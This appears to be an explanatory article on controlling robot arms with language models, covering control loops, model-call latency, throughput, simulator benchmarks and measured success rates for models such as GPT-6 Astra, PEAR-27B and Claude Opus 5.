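# Replacing slow language-model control of robots with fast skills and policies

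## How a robot is controlled and where a language model fits in

A robot arm carries out a task by repeating a short cycle. Sensors detect where the arm and the objects around it are, software decides what to do next, and the motors move the arm. Since about 2022, researchers have been using large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, to make that decision, and by 2026 the strongest can control an arm with very little help. Given camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", the model chooses where the gripper should go, receives new images once the arm has moved, and chooses again.

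A large reasoning model usually runs in a data centre and takes seconds or tens of seconds to make each choice, while many tasks need a new command tens of times a second. In robotics, a policy is any rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next, so a language model can be one. Engineers who have watched a slow model finish a task therefore look for a fast policy to take over, meaning a program or small neural network that maps observations to robot commands at the rate the task needs. How much a fast policy can take over depends on what the slow model's job consists of, which is easier to see after looking at how robots work without a language model.

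### Picking up a cup, from the motors up

Suppose a cup stands on a table in front of an arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the standard recipe, described in the MIT course notes *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020), the gripper first moves to a "pregrasp" pose (a position and orientation) above the object. Stopping there keeps the fingers from knocking the cup over. The gripper then moves down to the grasp, closes, carries the object to its new place, opens and backs away. Tedrake's version assumes that the robot measures the object's location perfectly, that the object stays still until the fingers close, and that it doesn't slip afterwards. Each of these assumptions sometimes fails with real cups, so a robot has to keep measuring.

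At the lowest level, a controller keeps each joint where it should be. This loop runs at hundreds to a few thousand cycles a second, according to Lynch and Park's widely used textbook *Modern Robotics* (2017). The control rate is the number of commands sent per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the documentation for an arm that many laboratories use, describes a link to the arm that runs at 1,000 Hz in both directions. In each cycle, the arm returns joint positions, velocities, torques and contact signals, and accepts a new torque, joint position, velocity or gripper pose.

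The calculation inside the loop is small. In its simplest form the controller measures the joint's angle and commands a velocity in proportion to the gap:

velocity = K × (desired angle − measured angle)

With K at 10 per second, the joint closes 98% of a gap in about 0.4 seconds. If the desired angle is moving, the joint trails it by the target's speed divided by K, so at half a radian per second it lags by about three degrees. Lynch and Park prefer a controller that adds the planned velocity to the command, so that the joint starts moving before any error appears, and also adds a term for accumulated error.

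Control that keeps measuring and correcting in this way is called closed loop. Open-loop control sends the planned velocities without reading the joint, so small errors accumulate. The same distinction applies at higher levels of control. A program that photographs the table once, computes a path and plays it back is open loop with respect to the cup, even though the joint controllers correct errors a thousand times a second. If somebody moves the cup after the photograph, the arm still moves accurately to the cup's old position.

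Raising K increases speed only up to a point. One reason, Lynch and Park note, is that late in each cycle the motor is still responding to an outdated measurement. In a motor loop this delay is about a millisecond. Latency, the time between taking an observation and starting the action based on it, can grow to ten seconds or more with a slow model in the loop.

People rarely plan a grasp in joint angles because it is far easier to state an end-effector target, the pose that the gripper (the "end effector") should reach, usually with how far the fingers should open. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that turns such a target into joint angles, and it involves no learning. Take a flat arm with two one-metre links. To put its tip 0.366 metres along and 1.366 metres up, the shoulder can turn to 30 degrees and the elbow to 90, and a textbook iterative method finds that answer in three steps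 from a rough first guess. A shoulder at 120 degrees and an elbow at −90 put the tip on the same spot, but with the forearm pointing another way. For a full pose in three dimensions, an arm with six joints typically has a finite number of solutions and an arm with more than six has infinitely many, unless the target is out of reach, in which case there are none. The iterative method tends to settle on the solution closest to its starting guess, so starting from the arm's present angles usually gives a sensible result.

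The layer above the geometry decides, moment to moment, where the gripper should go next. A fixed path may be enough for a cup that stands still. If the cup slides, or the fingers have to work their way around a handle, this layer needs new observations tens of times a second. Neural networks in this layer often predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, in one call. At 25 Hz, a chunk of 25 commands covers one second, during which the arm runs open loop with respect to the cup.

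The top layer decides what the robot should do, including whether a cup is the one the person meant, whether a spoon has to come out of it first, and whether the last grasp worked. One decision every few seconds is usually enough.

### Where a language model can sit

A language model has the least demanding role at the top of the control system, where it plans using a fixed set of skills. Engineers build or train short behaviours, such as "find the cup" and "pick up the cup", and the model chooses which to run next. It is called once per skill and doesn't control the robot's motion, so it can't choose an action outside the set. If the only grasping skill approaches from above, the robot can't pick up a cup that must be lifted by its handle.

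A language model can also write a program that controls the robot. In Code as Policies, a 2023 system, the model wrote code that called the robot's control functions. Such code can find a cup, compute the poses and issue the motions, and the model doesn't need to be running while the code executes.

A language model can also supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network trained on robot data to map images and an instruction directly to motions. The language model sends the VLA a short instruction, checks what happened and decides whether to go on. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such systems. In one of them, Harness VLA, the language model calls a VLA with fixed weights through a single command, alongside ordinary motion routines. The system verifies every call, and a minority of the calls go to the VLA. Each part can be replaced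 in this design, but at every handoff the system has to re-establish what state the robot is in and what it was trying to do. Another study in the survey found that the rules for ending a VLA's turn, and how well the VLA follows instructions, matter as much as the size of the language model that does the planning.

Finally, the language model can pick the motion targets itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, call this "LLM as policy" and require that no learned policy stand between the language model and the robot, and that the language model's weights stay fixed. A language model fine-tuned to turn observations into actions would count as a VLA. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between policies that need training on action data and pretrained models that control a robot without further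 training.

Zhang and colleagues' set-up still relies on a lot of ordinary software. On each turn of the loop, the model receives three camera views, the arm's state, the text of everything so far and the number of steps left, then either requests a gripper motion or gives up. The researchers left out ready-made "pick" and "place" commands because those would have solved part of the task outside the model. Conventional code checks the requested target and, if it is impossible, returns an error without moving the arm. Otherwise, the code works out the joint path, runs it at 25 Hz, and returns new images and the distance by which the gripper missed. The model decides only once per motion, and nothing corrects for a cup that moves between decisions.

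The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompt, observations, tools and limits, and harnesses for direct control vary considerably. In *SOLVE* (2026), the model can send a sequence of key poses in one call. It can also request the three-dimensional coordinates of a few pixels without moving the arm, so it doesn't have to estimate where a cup's rim is from a flat image. The boundary of direct control is also loose. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, includes models that output poses, displacements, joint commands or action chunks, as well as models that reuse stored skills, but it puts programs written for a single task under "code as policy".

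### A short history

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) presented SayCan, which used a language model as the planner for a kitchen robot with 551 skills. The system scored each candidate skill by multiplying two numbers: the probability that the language model gave to the skill's description as a sensible next step, and a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. When asked for help with a spill, a language model alone might suggest a vacuum cleaner, but SayCan went to find a sponge.

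Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the time. Without the success estimates, it chose a correct plan only 67% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the planning rate fell by only 3 points and the execution rate by 14, so planning transferred to the new room much better than the motor skills did. SayCan's weak point was that a skill could fail without the planner receiving any feedback about it.

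*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) closed that loop by adding feedback to the model's prompt, including whether the last skill had worked, which objects were in view, and what a person had answered. On a simulated table with random disturbances, the robot had to put blocks into bowls of the same colour. It succeeded in 56% of episodes when the model received only a list of objects, 70% when it also received success reports, and 82% when it received the object list with a running description of progress. A policy that the researchers had trained directly on the long instructions never succeeded. The robot's motions still came from skills that other people had built or trained beforehand.

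A year later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) merged the planner and the policy in *RT-2*. They took models trained on web images and text and trained them further on demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months. They represented each motion as text by dividing every dimension of the gripper's movement into 256 steps and writing the result as a string of whole numbers. They also coined the term vision-language-action model. RT-2 could act on words that were missing from its robot data, such as an instruction to place an object on a particular number, but its physical skills stayed within what the demonstrations covered. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in the cloud at 1 to 3 Hz, and a version with 5 billion ran at about 5 Hz. That was fast enough for an arm moving carefully in an office kitchen, but quicker work needs tens of hertz.

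For some years afterwards, the common view was that general language models might help with planning but were unfit for full control. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists the reasons people gave, which were too much latency, poor spatial intelligence and a weak grasp of cause and effect. That view began to change in 2026. General models now control robot arms directly, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, outscored all 40 trained policies on a public simulation benchmark. On real arms, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, found that frontier models could perform a variety of manipulation tasks but were not precise or efficient enough to complete them within a practical number of actions. Isola expects that the remaining limits can be overcome, including latency from slow thinking and slow internet connections.

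### "System 1" and "System 2"

Robotics papers often borrow two terms from psychology that Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book made famous. System 1 is quick, automatic thinking, and System 2 is slow deliberation. In a robot, System 2 is usually a language model that plans, and System 1 is a trained policy that moves the arm. Qin and colleagues add a System 0 for inverse kinematics and other explicit calculations. Some of the systems in their survey divide the work as follows.

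| System | Slow part | What it passes down | Fast part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | vision-language model, 7–9 Hz | one vector of numbers | policy, 200 Hz |
| GR00T N1 | reasoning module, 10 Hz | vectors of numbers | action module, 120 Hz |
| Ground Slow, Move Fast | planner, 2 Hz | a goal point in the image | policy, 30 Hz, with a tracking controller beneath |
| Hi Robot | vision-language model, about 1 Hz | a subtask in words | VLA |

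Vectors can carry more information, but a person or a program can check words and image points for mistakes before the arm moves.

The labels describe how fast a component runs and what it hands to the next one. They don't mean that a robot thinks as people do, or that the slow component can't choose motions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's results challenge a strict division, but that fast and precise trained control is still necessary. The labels are also used loosely. Qin and colleagues describe a product that its maker, TypeSafe, calls a System One model, although it only answers multiple-choice questions about a written description.

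The labels also don't determine how to divide the work for a given task. When a slow model directs the arm towards a cup, each call identifies the cup, works out that it is full and has to stay upright, chooses to grip it by the handle, estimates where the handle is and sets the next target. A second later, it will still be the same cup and the handle will still be the right place to hold it, but the cup may have moved and the gripper certainly will have. To replace the slow model with something faster, a designer has to decide which parts of its work the robot must redo at every step and which it can do once and keep.

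## Working out how long a model call may take

Whether a slow model can do a job depends on how long one decision takes and how long the task allows, and an engineer can estimate both before using a robot. An arm picking up a cup from a table can wait a minute for its next instruction and lose only time. If the cup is on a conveyor belt, it will have moved away by then, and a legged robot that waits a minute for a command will have fallen.

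### Where the time goes

A decision starts when a camera takes a picture. The picture travels to the computer that runs the model, the model processes its prompt and generates an answer, the answer travels back, and the arm moves. Latency is the time from the picture until the arm starts to move, and the full cycle also includes the motion.

Getting a camera image takes little time. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30 milliseconds to render a simulated image, and a real camera running at 30 Hz delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. The network delay can be shorter than that or much longer. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes about 5 milliseconds over WiFi 7, 25 over 5G, and 200 over a wired link to a slow cloud region.

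The time a model takes to read its prompt depends on how much history the prompt contains. Models process text and images as tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PEAR-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters trained to choose a gripper's next pose. Its prompt keeps every earlier picture and answer, which comes to about 34,800 tokens on average. Servers reduce the reading time by storing the part of the prompt that they have already processed. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, stored text made up at least 90% of the input.

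Most of the time goes on writing the answer, including the chain of thought that comes before it:

generation time = output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *RoMA*, timed PEAR-27B on two H100 data-centre chips across 60 simulated tabletop tasks. The model wrote 3,258 tokens per turn at 77.1 tokens per second, which gives 42.3 seconds, close to the measured average of 42.23. The match is a weak test because 77.1 is an "effective" rate, calculated by dividing the token count by the length of the whole call. The rate is useful for planning because it already includes the time spent reading the prompt.

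*CoTinyVLA* (2026) has better evidence that the token count determines how long a call takes. Its model has fewer than a billion parameters, yet writing 69 tokens of reasoning took 2,437 of the 2,763 milliseconds in one inference step. Writing 26 tokens took 1,047 of 1,370. The rest of each step took about 320 milliseconds, so the model has a small fixed delay and then takes more time for each token. Even a model this small needs seconds if it writes a few sentences before it acts.

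Planning should also account for calls that take much longer than average. A tenth of PEAR-27B's calls took 108 seconds or longer. Tang and colleagues report that its chain of thought occasionally reaches 32,000 tokens, which at 77 tokens per second takes nearly seven minutes for one move.

Published timings often cover only part of the cycle. *World Tokens* (2026) reports 62 milliseconds for a VLA, excluding image capture, transport, communication with the robot and the motion itself. In that time the VLA produces a chunk of eight commands, which the paper converts into about 129 actions per second. But all eight commands come from the same image, so the robot can react to something new at most 16 times a second, and a link that added 200 milliseconds would cut that to about four.

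### Robots that fall over

Some robots have to keep correcting themselves to stay upright. In the study *Claude plays robotics* (Anthropic, July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues let language models set the joint commands of a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid. They estimate that doing this in real time would take roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Model calls without any reasoning took 2.5 to 5 seconds each, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

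A stick standing on its end shows why a delay of this size is too long for keeping balance. Once the stick leans, gravity tips it further, and the effect grows with the lean. If the weight sits 30 cm above the floor, roughly where a dog-sized robot carries it, a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 0.7 seconds. If a model takes 2.5 seconds to answer, the stick has already fallen, and even a good answer can't help.

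However, the limit applies only to the layer that keeps the robot upright. When the models wrote a Python controller instead of choosing each command, several balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. The models could also steer the robot by occasionally sending a direction and speed to a trained walking policy, which moved the legs.

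An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, and Berman and colleagues expect waiting to cause it far fewer problems. But the things it holds can still be unstable. In *Mind2Act World*, a benchmark of 30 simulated tasks by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed in all 30 attempts to lift a tray with loose balls on it, every time during the lift. Each motion ran open loop until the next picture, so nothing corrected a ball that had started to roll. None of the six trained policies managed the task either, although they answered in under half a second. They too carried out several commands before using a new picture, so a short call isn't enough if the robot doesn't use the fresh picture.

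### Objects that move

An arm that acts on an old picture misses a moving object by a distance that is easy to work out:

position error = object speed × latency

On a conveyor moving at 10 cm per second, a 2.5-second call leaves the gripper 25 cm behind. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra took 9.2 seconds per call on tasks that tested physical execution, which would leave the gripper 92 cm behind. PEAR-27B took 42 seconds, which would leave it more than four metres behind. The time allowed is the error that the task tolerates divided by the object's speed. To place something within 3 cm of a target moving at 10 cm per second, the robot has 0.3 seconds.

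A model can aim ahead of the object, and then only its error in estimating the speed matters. If it misjudges the conveyor's speed by 5%, it misses by a little over 1 cm after 2.5 seconds and by 21 cm after 42 seconds. Aiming ahead works for conveyors, which run steadily, but works badly for a cup in somebody's hand.

Wen and colleagues built VLALagBench to measure how much such delays lower the success rates of trained policies. They took four tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and moved the target around a closed path at constant speeds from nearly zero to 20 cm per second. The robot had to drop a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. They tested three VLAs that almost never fail when the scene is still, added delays of 0 to 250 milliseconds, and ran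 200 attempts under each condition.

When the targets moved at 10 cm per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate of π0.5, one of the VLAs, at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a bowl fell much less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets hardly moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

The researchers trace the differences to how much precision the task demands and whether the arm has to keep moving. The bowl's centre had to land within 3 cm of the plate's, while the basket had an opening 12.2 cm wide. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 cm, which uses up two-thirds of the bowl's margin. In the simplest set-up, the arm stands still while the policy computes, and at 200 milliseconds these pauses slowed its approach to the basket by 34%, so it fell behind. When the researchers let the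 arm carry on with its previous chunk during the computation, π0.5's success at the basket task rose from 48.5% to 81.5%, but that of GR00T N1.7, another of the VLAs, rose only from 30% to 32%.

They then reduced both effects to a single number, λ. A delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does, so success at speed v with a delay is about the same as success at speed λv without one:

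λ = 1 + a × (added age of the picture ÷ usual age) + b × (steps spent waiting ÷ steps spent moving)

The constants a and b are fitted to test runs for each policy and task. For π0.5 on the bowl task, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. The policy runs five commands per call, so without a delay the image used for a command is on average two steps old. A delay of 100 milliseconds adds another two steps and makes the arm wait two steps for every five that it moves. That gives a λ of about 1.46, so a plate moving at 10 cm per second is as hard to hit as one moving at 14.6 cm per second without a delay. For the drawer, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so pauses cause nearly all the harm. On delays left out of the fit, the formula predicted π0.5's success rate with a root-mean-square error of 5.7 percentage points. It fitted GR00T N1.7 poorly, and some of that model's constants came out negative.

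These results provide little direct evidence about slow models. The longest delay in VLALagBench is a tenth of the fastest model call that Berman and colleagues describe. The policies had learned from demonstrations in which the objects stayed still, and they move their hands at about the same pace however fast the target moves. When the target moved at 20 cm per second, π0.5 succeeded in only 5% to 46% of attempts even with no delay, so the policies themselves cause some of the failures. Still, if a delay of a tenth of a second can nearly halve success at setting down a bowl, a robot that waits several seconds for a call cannot succeed at that task unless something faster corrects the last part of the motion.

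### Tasks per hour

A fixed arm among objects that stay put can safely wait as long as it likes. What suffers is throughput, the number of tasks it completes in an hour:

tasks per hour = 3,600 × success rate ÷ (decisions per task × (latency + motion time))

Suppose a task takes 12 decisions, each followed by two seconds of motion, and the robot always succeeds.

| Time per model call | Example | Tasks per hour | Share of time the arm is moving |
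|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | no waiting | 150 | 100% |
| 4.3 s | PEAR-27B on the fastest chip tested | 48 | 32% |
| 11.0 s | GPT-6 Astra, average across Mind2Act World | 23 | 15% |
| 42.2 s | PEAR-27B on two H100s | 7 | 5% |

Failures lower these numbers further, and they can take longer than successes. In Hu and colleagues' tests, PEAR-27B took an average of 178 seconds on the tasks it solved but 584 seconds over all tasks, 568 of which were spent on model calls. When the arm gets stuck, the system keeps calling the model until its budget runs out.

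A slower model that succeeds more often can still complete fewer tasks per hour. On the Mind2Act World tasks that test physical execution, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 39.0% of episodes at 16.8 minutes each, or about 1.4 successes an hour. X-VLA, a trained VLA, succeeded half as often but took 6.5 minutes per episode, or about 1.8 successes an hour. On the tasks that test memory, GPT-6 Astra had the higher rate, with about 1.7 successes an hour against 0.75 for KinRT, the fastest of the trained policies. These rates ignore any damage done by failed attempts, which is reasonable when a robot presses a simulated button but much less so when it handles a real glass. The episode times also include the simulator's own computing.

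RoboTeam tests agents on long jobs, such as building a picture out of coloured cubes. The agents control between 4 and 16 arms, working only from camera images. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, finished 28 of the 36 jobs when it could choose how to divide the work. The median job took 3.5 hours. The agents spent 58% of their time thinking, 37% using the robot and 5% running code. In one run plotted in detail, at least one agent was thinking 90% of the time, while at least one arm was moving 43% of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that quicker decisions would shorten the work more than quicker motion.

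Running several agents in parallel can also save time. On the largest teams, a single agent in charge of every arm needed a median of 22 hours, while a controller with one worker agent per arm needed 5.5 hours. Using worker agents took more than 1.9 times as many tokens, and it only helps where the work splits into parts that different arms can do at the same time.

### Benchmarks that stop the clock

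*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that many published results for language models on robots come from simulators that pause while the model runs. It argues that a fair comparison in a moving world has to count each system's reaction time as part of its performance.

Berman and colleagues had a good reason to freeze the simulator. Many of their tests would otherwise have failed just because the models reacted too slowly, and they wanted to know how well the models could do at best. But the score is misleading if read as a forecast for a real robot.

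Mind2Act World, which freezes during every model call and measures deadlines in simulated time, shows how large the difference could be. In one of its tasks, the robot has to press a button while a light is on, which lasts from 4.0 seconds at the easiest level to 2.6 at the hardest. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts. Its calls on this group of tasks averaged 9.2 seconds, so on a real bench the light would usually have gone out before the first answer arrived. The same applies to picking objects off a conveyor, where it succeeded in 77% of attempts. Those two tasks accounted for 50 of its 117 successes in the group. G0.5, a trained VLA, succeeded in only 37% of attempts on the light task, but it answers in 0.17 seconds and would probably keep most of that score if the simulation did not pause. Huang and colleagues say that GPT-6 Astra's lead on timed tasks depends on the pause.

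If nothing in the scene moves by itself, freezing the simulator doesn't change the success rate and hides only how long the tasks take. But two systems with equal success rates may differ by a factor of ten in how much work they do in the same time, and the reader can't tell unless the researchers also report elapsed time, as Huang and colleagues do.

RoboTeam keeps the clock running while the model responds, but its designers chose tasks that need no fast reactions because language models take seconds to respond. Its results therefore show how waiting affects the length of a task, but very little about acting on outdated images. VLALagBench keeps its targets moving during the delay but tests only fast policies. Finding out how a slow model copes with a conveyor requires combining these results with the distance formula or running the test with the clock on.

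### Whether a faster model is enough

Improvements in chips and software may not remove these delays by themselves. Tang and colleagues ran PEAR-27B on three devices. It wrote 52 tokens per second on a laptop with an M5 Max chip, 221 on an RTX 5090 graphics card and 747 on a GB300, a data-centre chip. The GB300's rate is nearly ten times the rate in Hu and colleagues' test, but a turn at PEAR-27B's usual length of 3,230 tokens still takes 4.3 seconds.

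Dividing the same 3,230 tokens by the time each kind of task allows shows how far there is to go.

| Task | Time allowed per decision | Tokens per second needed | Multiple of the fastest rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a legged robot | 12 ms | about 270,000 | 360 |
| Setting a bowl within 3 cm on a plate moving at 10 cm/s | 300 ms | about 11,000 | 14 |
| Fixed arm, thinking no longer than it moves | 2 s | about 1,600 | 2 |

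The bottom row is within reach of ordinary progress, and the middle one might be in some years. Balancing looks out of reach for any model that writes out its reasoning first, and dropping the reasoning doesn't make it fast enough. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the model with the shortest answers still wrote 163 tokens per call. At 747 tokens per second, that takes 0.22 seconds, which allows fewer than five decisions a second. Hu and colleagues describe reactive control at 10 to 50 Hz as an open gap.

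Faster chips also don't reduce network delay. A 5G link takes 25 milliseconds, about twice the 12 milliseconds available for balancing, and a slow cloud link takes 200 of the 300 milliseconds available for the moving plate. Wen and colleagues show the effect with π0.5 and a plate moving at 7.5 cm per second. On an RTX 4090 over local WiFi, total latency was 38 milliseconds and the policy succeeded in 95% of attempts. On an H100, a faster chip, over a slow cloud connection, latency was 218 milliseconds and the policy succeeded in 41.5% of attempts at the best setting they found. For moving targets, a slower computer next to the robot can work better than a faster one far away.

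The remaining option is to shorten the reasoning, which a developer can do today. At PEAR-27B's low reasoning setting, the model writes 860 tokens per turn instead of 3,230, and a turn on the GB300 takes 1.1 seconds, but its success rate on LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9%. Tang and colleagues conclude that most of what the model can do comes from reasoning at length before each move.

Whether the time saved by shorter reasoning makes up for the extra failures depends on how fast the hardware is. With 12 decisions and two-second motions as before, the GB300 would give about 21 successes an hour on the low setting and about 35 on the long one. At 77 tokens per second, the two settings tie at about five an hour. So a faster chip makes long reasoning more attractive, provided that a failed attempt wastes only time. These figures slightly overstate the GB300's results, because its speed comes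 from compressed weights that lower the model's accuracy and lengthen its reasoning, while Tang and colleagues measured success with the uncompressed weights.

Training can also shorten the reasoning without such a large loss. RoMA-27B, which Hu and colleagues trained from the same base model as PEAR-27B, writes 378 tokens per turn. For a fixed arm among still objects, the first reductions in call time help most. In the example above, cutting the call from 42 seconds to 4.3 multiplies output by seven, but halving it again raises output only from 48 tasks an hour to 72. By then the arm spends about as long moving as waiting, so shortening the call further can at most double the output.

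## What the slow model can and cannot do when given time

Speeding up a slow controller only makes sense for tasks it can already do. Tests that pause the simulator while the model thinks are a good way to identify those tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success rate ranged from 7% to 98% of episodes across the 12 benchmarks that Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) analysed in *AgentRoboCritic*, so an engineer needs to know which tasks a score covers and what the model had available.

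### The RoboDojo evaluation

RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, with at most 100 model calls per episode. Astra chose every gripper target from camera images. It succeeded in 472 of 2,100 episodes, or 22.48%, while the best of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released five months before Astra, reached 0.88% with the same tools, so Astra's result doesn't extend to language models in general.

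Astra's prompt included text from the benchmark's wiki that described each task and the stages that earn partial credit, while the public policies had run without it. The text gave no sequence of actions, but Astra led by only three points, so this advantage may have decided which system came first.

The ranking has changed since then. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a comparison across benchmarks, ranks Astra sixth. By November, the best trained policy, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, had scored 42% on RoboDojo, and Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65%. Zhang and colleagues' results are still useful because they break Astra's score down by type of task.

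| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy for that type |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 4.4% |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% |

The differences between single tasks are larger still.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
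| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

In recordings of single episodes, Astra often seemed to work out what to do in the tasks it failed. In the mahjong task it identified the correct tile but never succeeded in 50 attempts. In the tower task it knocked over the blocks already standing while reaching for the next one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set-up may have contributed to these failures, since Astra had no depth measurements and its only motion command can't express continuous contact.

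Another experiment added one correct demonstration to Astra's prompt, recorded with the objects in a different arrangement. Over 340 attempts across 34 tasks, success fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one made of images and gripper poses, and to 12.9% with one described in words. The drop with images could be chance. In that comparison, 48 attempts changed from success to failure and 31 changed the other way, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in fourteen. With words the split was 52 to 18, which is very unlikely to be chance. On the 15 tasks that Astra had failed every time without help, the demonstrations produced two successes in 300 attempts. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new arrangement, or it may have already understood the task and lacked only precision, but the results don't show which.

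Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real arms after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe motions, some of which damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, and only one, stacking bowls, succeeded completely. This isn't an estimate of Astra's success rate, because the trials are a selected sample from testing that ended early. Anyone who plans to collect successful runs on a real arm will need limits on force and motion that don't depend on the model's judgment.

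### How single moves fail

Du and colleagues looked at individual moves to see where Astra's attempts go wrong. They had Astra state what each move was meant to achieve, then used Astra again to judge from the images whether the move had achieved it. On 400 moves that people also labelled, Astra's judgments matched theirs 79% of the time. Astra judged only 19 of the 264 moves that people had marked as failures to be successful, fewer than any other model the researchers tried, so it doesn't seem to be lenient when judging its own moves.

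Only 0.2% of the failed moves involved the wrong object, category or order. The judging model compared each move with Astra's stated intention, so this figure excludes cases where Astra intended to press the wrong button and did. It does show that Astra's hand nearly always goes for its intended target.

Most failures were physical. Failed grasps were the most common failure on nine of the ten benchmarks that don't involve touch sensing. Three in five failed grasps happened as the gripper closed, typically because it pinched a rim or closed just beside or above the object. On the two benchmarks with tight insertions, misalignment accounted for 75% and 86% of failed moves. Hands with several fingers are even harder to control, and *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled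 one directly.

Astra often repairs its mistakes, though the chance of a repair depends on what went wrong. About half of its successful episodes contained at least one failed move.

| What went wrong | Share that Astra later repaired |
|---|---|
| Motion stopped short | 68% |
| Failed grasp | 64% |
| Collision or unwanted displacement | 59% |
| Misalignment | 36% |
| Tool made contact without the intended effect | 30% |

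For the last two rows, Astra made nearly all of its repairs within 30 further moves. More time therefore helps with a cup it has failed to pick up, but much less with a plug a few millimetres out of line.

Other studies also find that extra time helps up to a point. On RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% success at the standard budget and 69.2% at ten times that budget. The best VLA in that comparison reached 28.0%.

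### A coding agent with the robot's own software

In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave a model far more to work with. They gave Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 5, a terminal on a simulated robot's computer, along with documentation and a few sample scripts for ROS 2, the standard software that connects a robot's sensors and motors. The agent could read depth images, which record the distance to the surface at each pixel, as well as joint positions and, on some robots, the force at the wrist. It had no access to the objects' true positions or to the benchmark's test for success. The simulator paused while the agent was thinking, and each episode allowed up to 500 turns or four hours.

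The agent succeeded in 99.0% of 700 episodes on CaP-Bench, a set of seven tasks for one or two arms. Programs written by human experts had scored 82.6%. The agent succeeded in 87.0% of 800 episodes on LIBERO-PRO, which takes familiar tabletop tasks and moves the objects or changes the instructions. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks for a robot that also has to drive around, it succeeded in 39.4% of 500 episodes.

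The clearest gain came on a CaP-Bench task in which the robot fits a nut over a peg. Three earlier agents had scored between 0% and 9%, and this one succeeded in all 100 attempts. In one recorded episode, it calculated the nut's position from the depth image. After the grasp, it compared the gap between the fingers, 30.35 mm, with the 30.4 mm it had measured for the nut's handle. The insertion program lowered the nut in seven short moves and read the force after each one. At least one of the earlier agents had no command for reading force in its simulation interface. The earlier agents also ran on older models, so part of the gain may come from the newer model.

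Giving the model more turns also stops helping much after a while. On the longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, Opus 5 had solved 50% of episodes within 100 turns and 70% within 200, but only 72.5% by the end. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 used all 500 turns in 22% of its episodes and succeeded in none of those. Sonnet 5 has cheaper tokens but cost $93 per success, compared with $19 for Opus 5, $14 for Astra at high reasoning effort and $11 for Claude Fable 5.1. A low price per token can therefore still mean a higher total cost for somebody who needs hundreds of successful runs to copy.

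### Why the benchmarks disagree

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that language models completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO tasks when they moved a simulated arm directly. Two months later, Chu and colleagues reported 87.0% on a harder version of LIBERO. The studies used different models, which could take different measurements and issue different commands.

| Study | Model | What it could sense | What it could command | Success |
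|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | images, gripper force | one gripper motion at a time | 5.5% on LIBERO |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | images, arm position | one gripper target at a time | 22.48% on RoboDojo |
| Chu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | images, depth, force | programs that it wrote itself | 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO |

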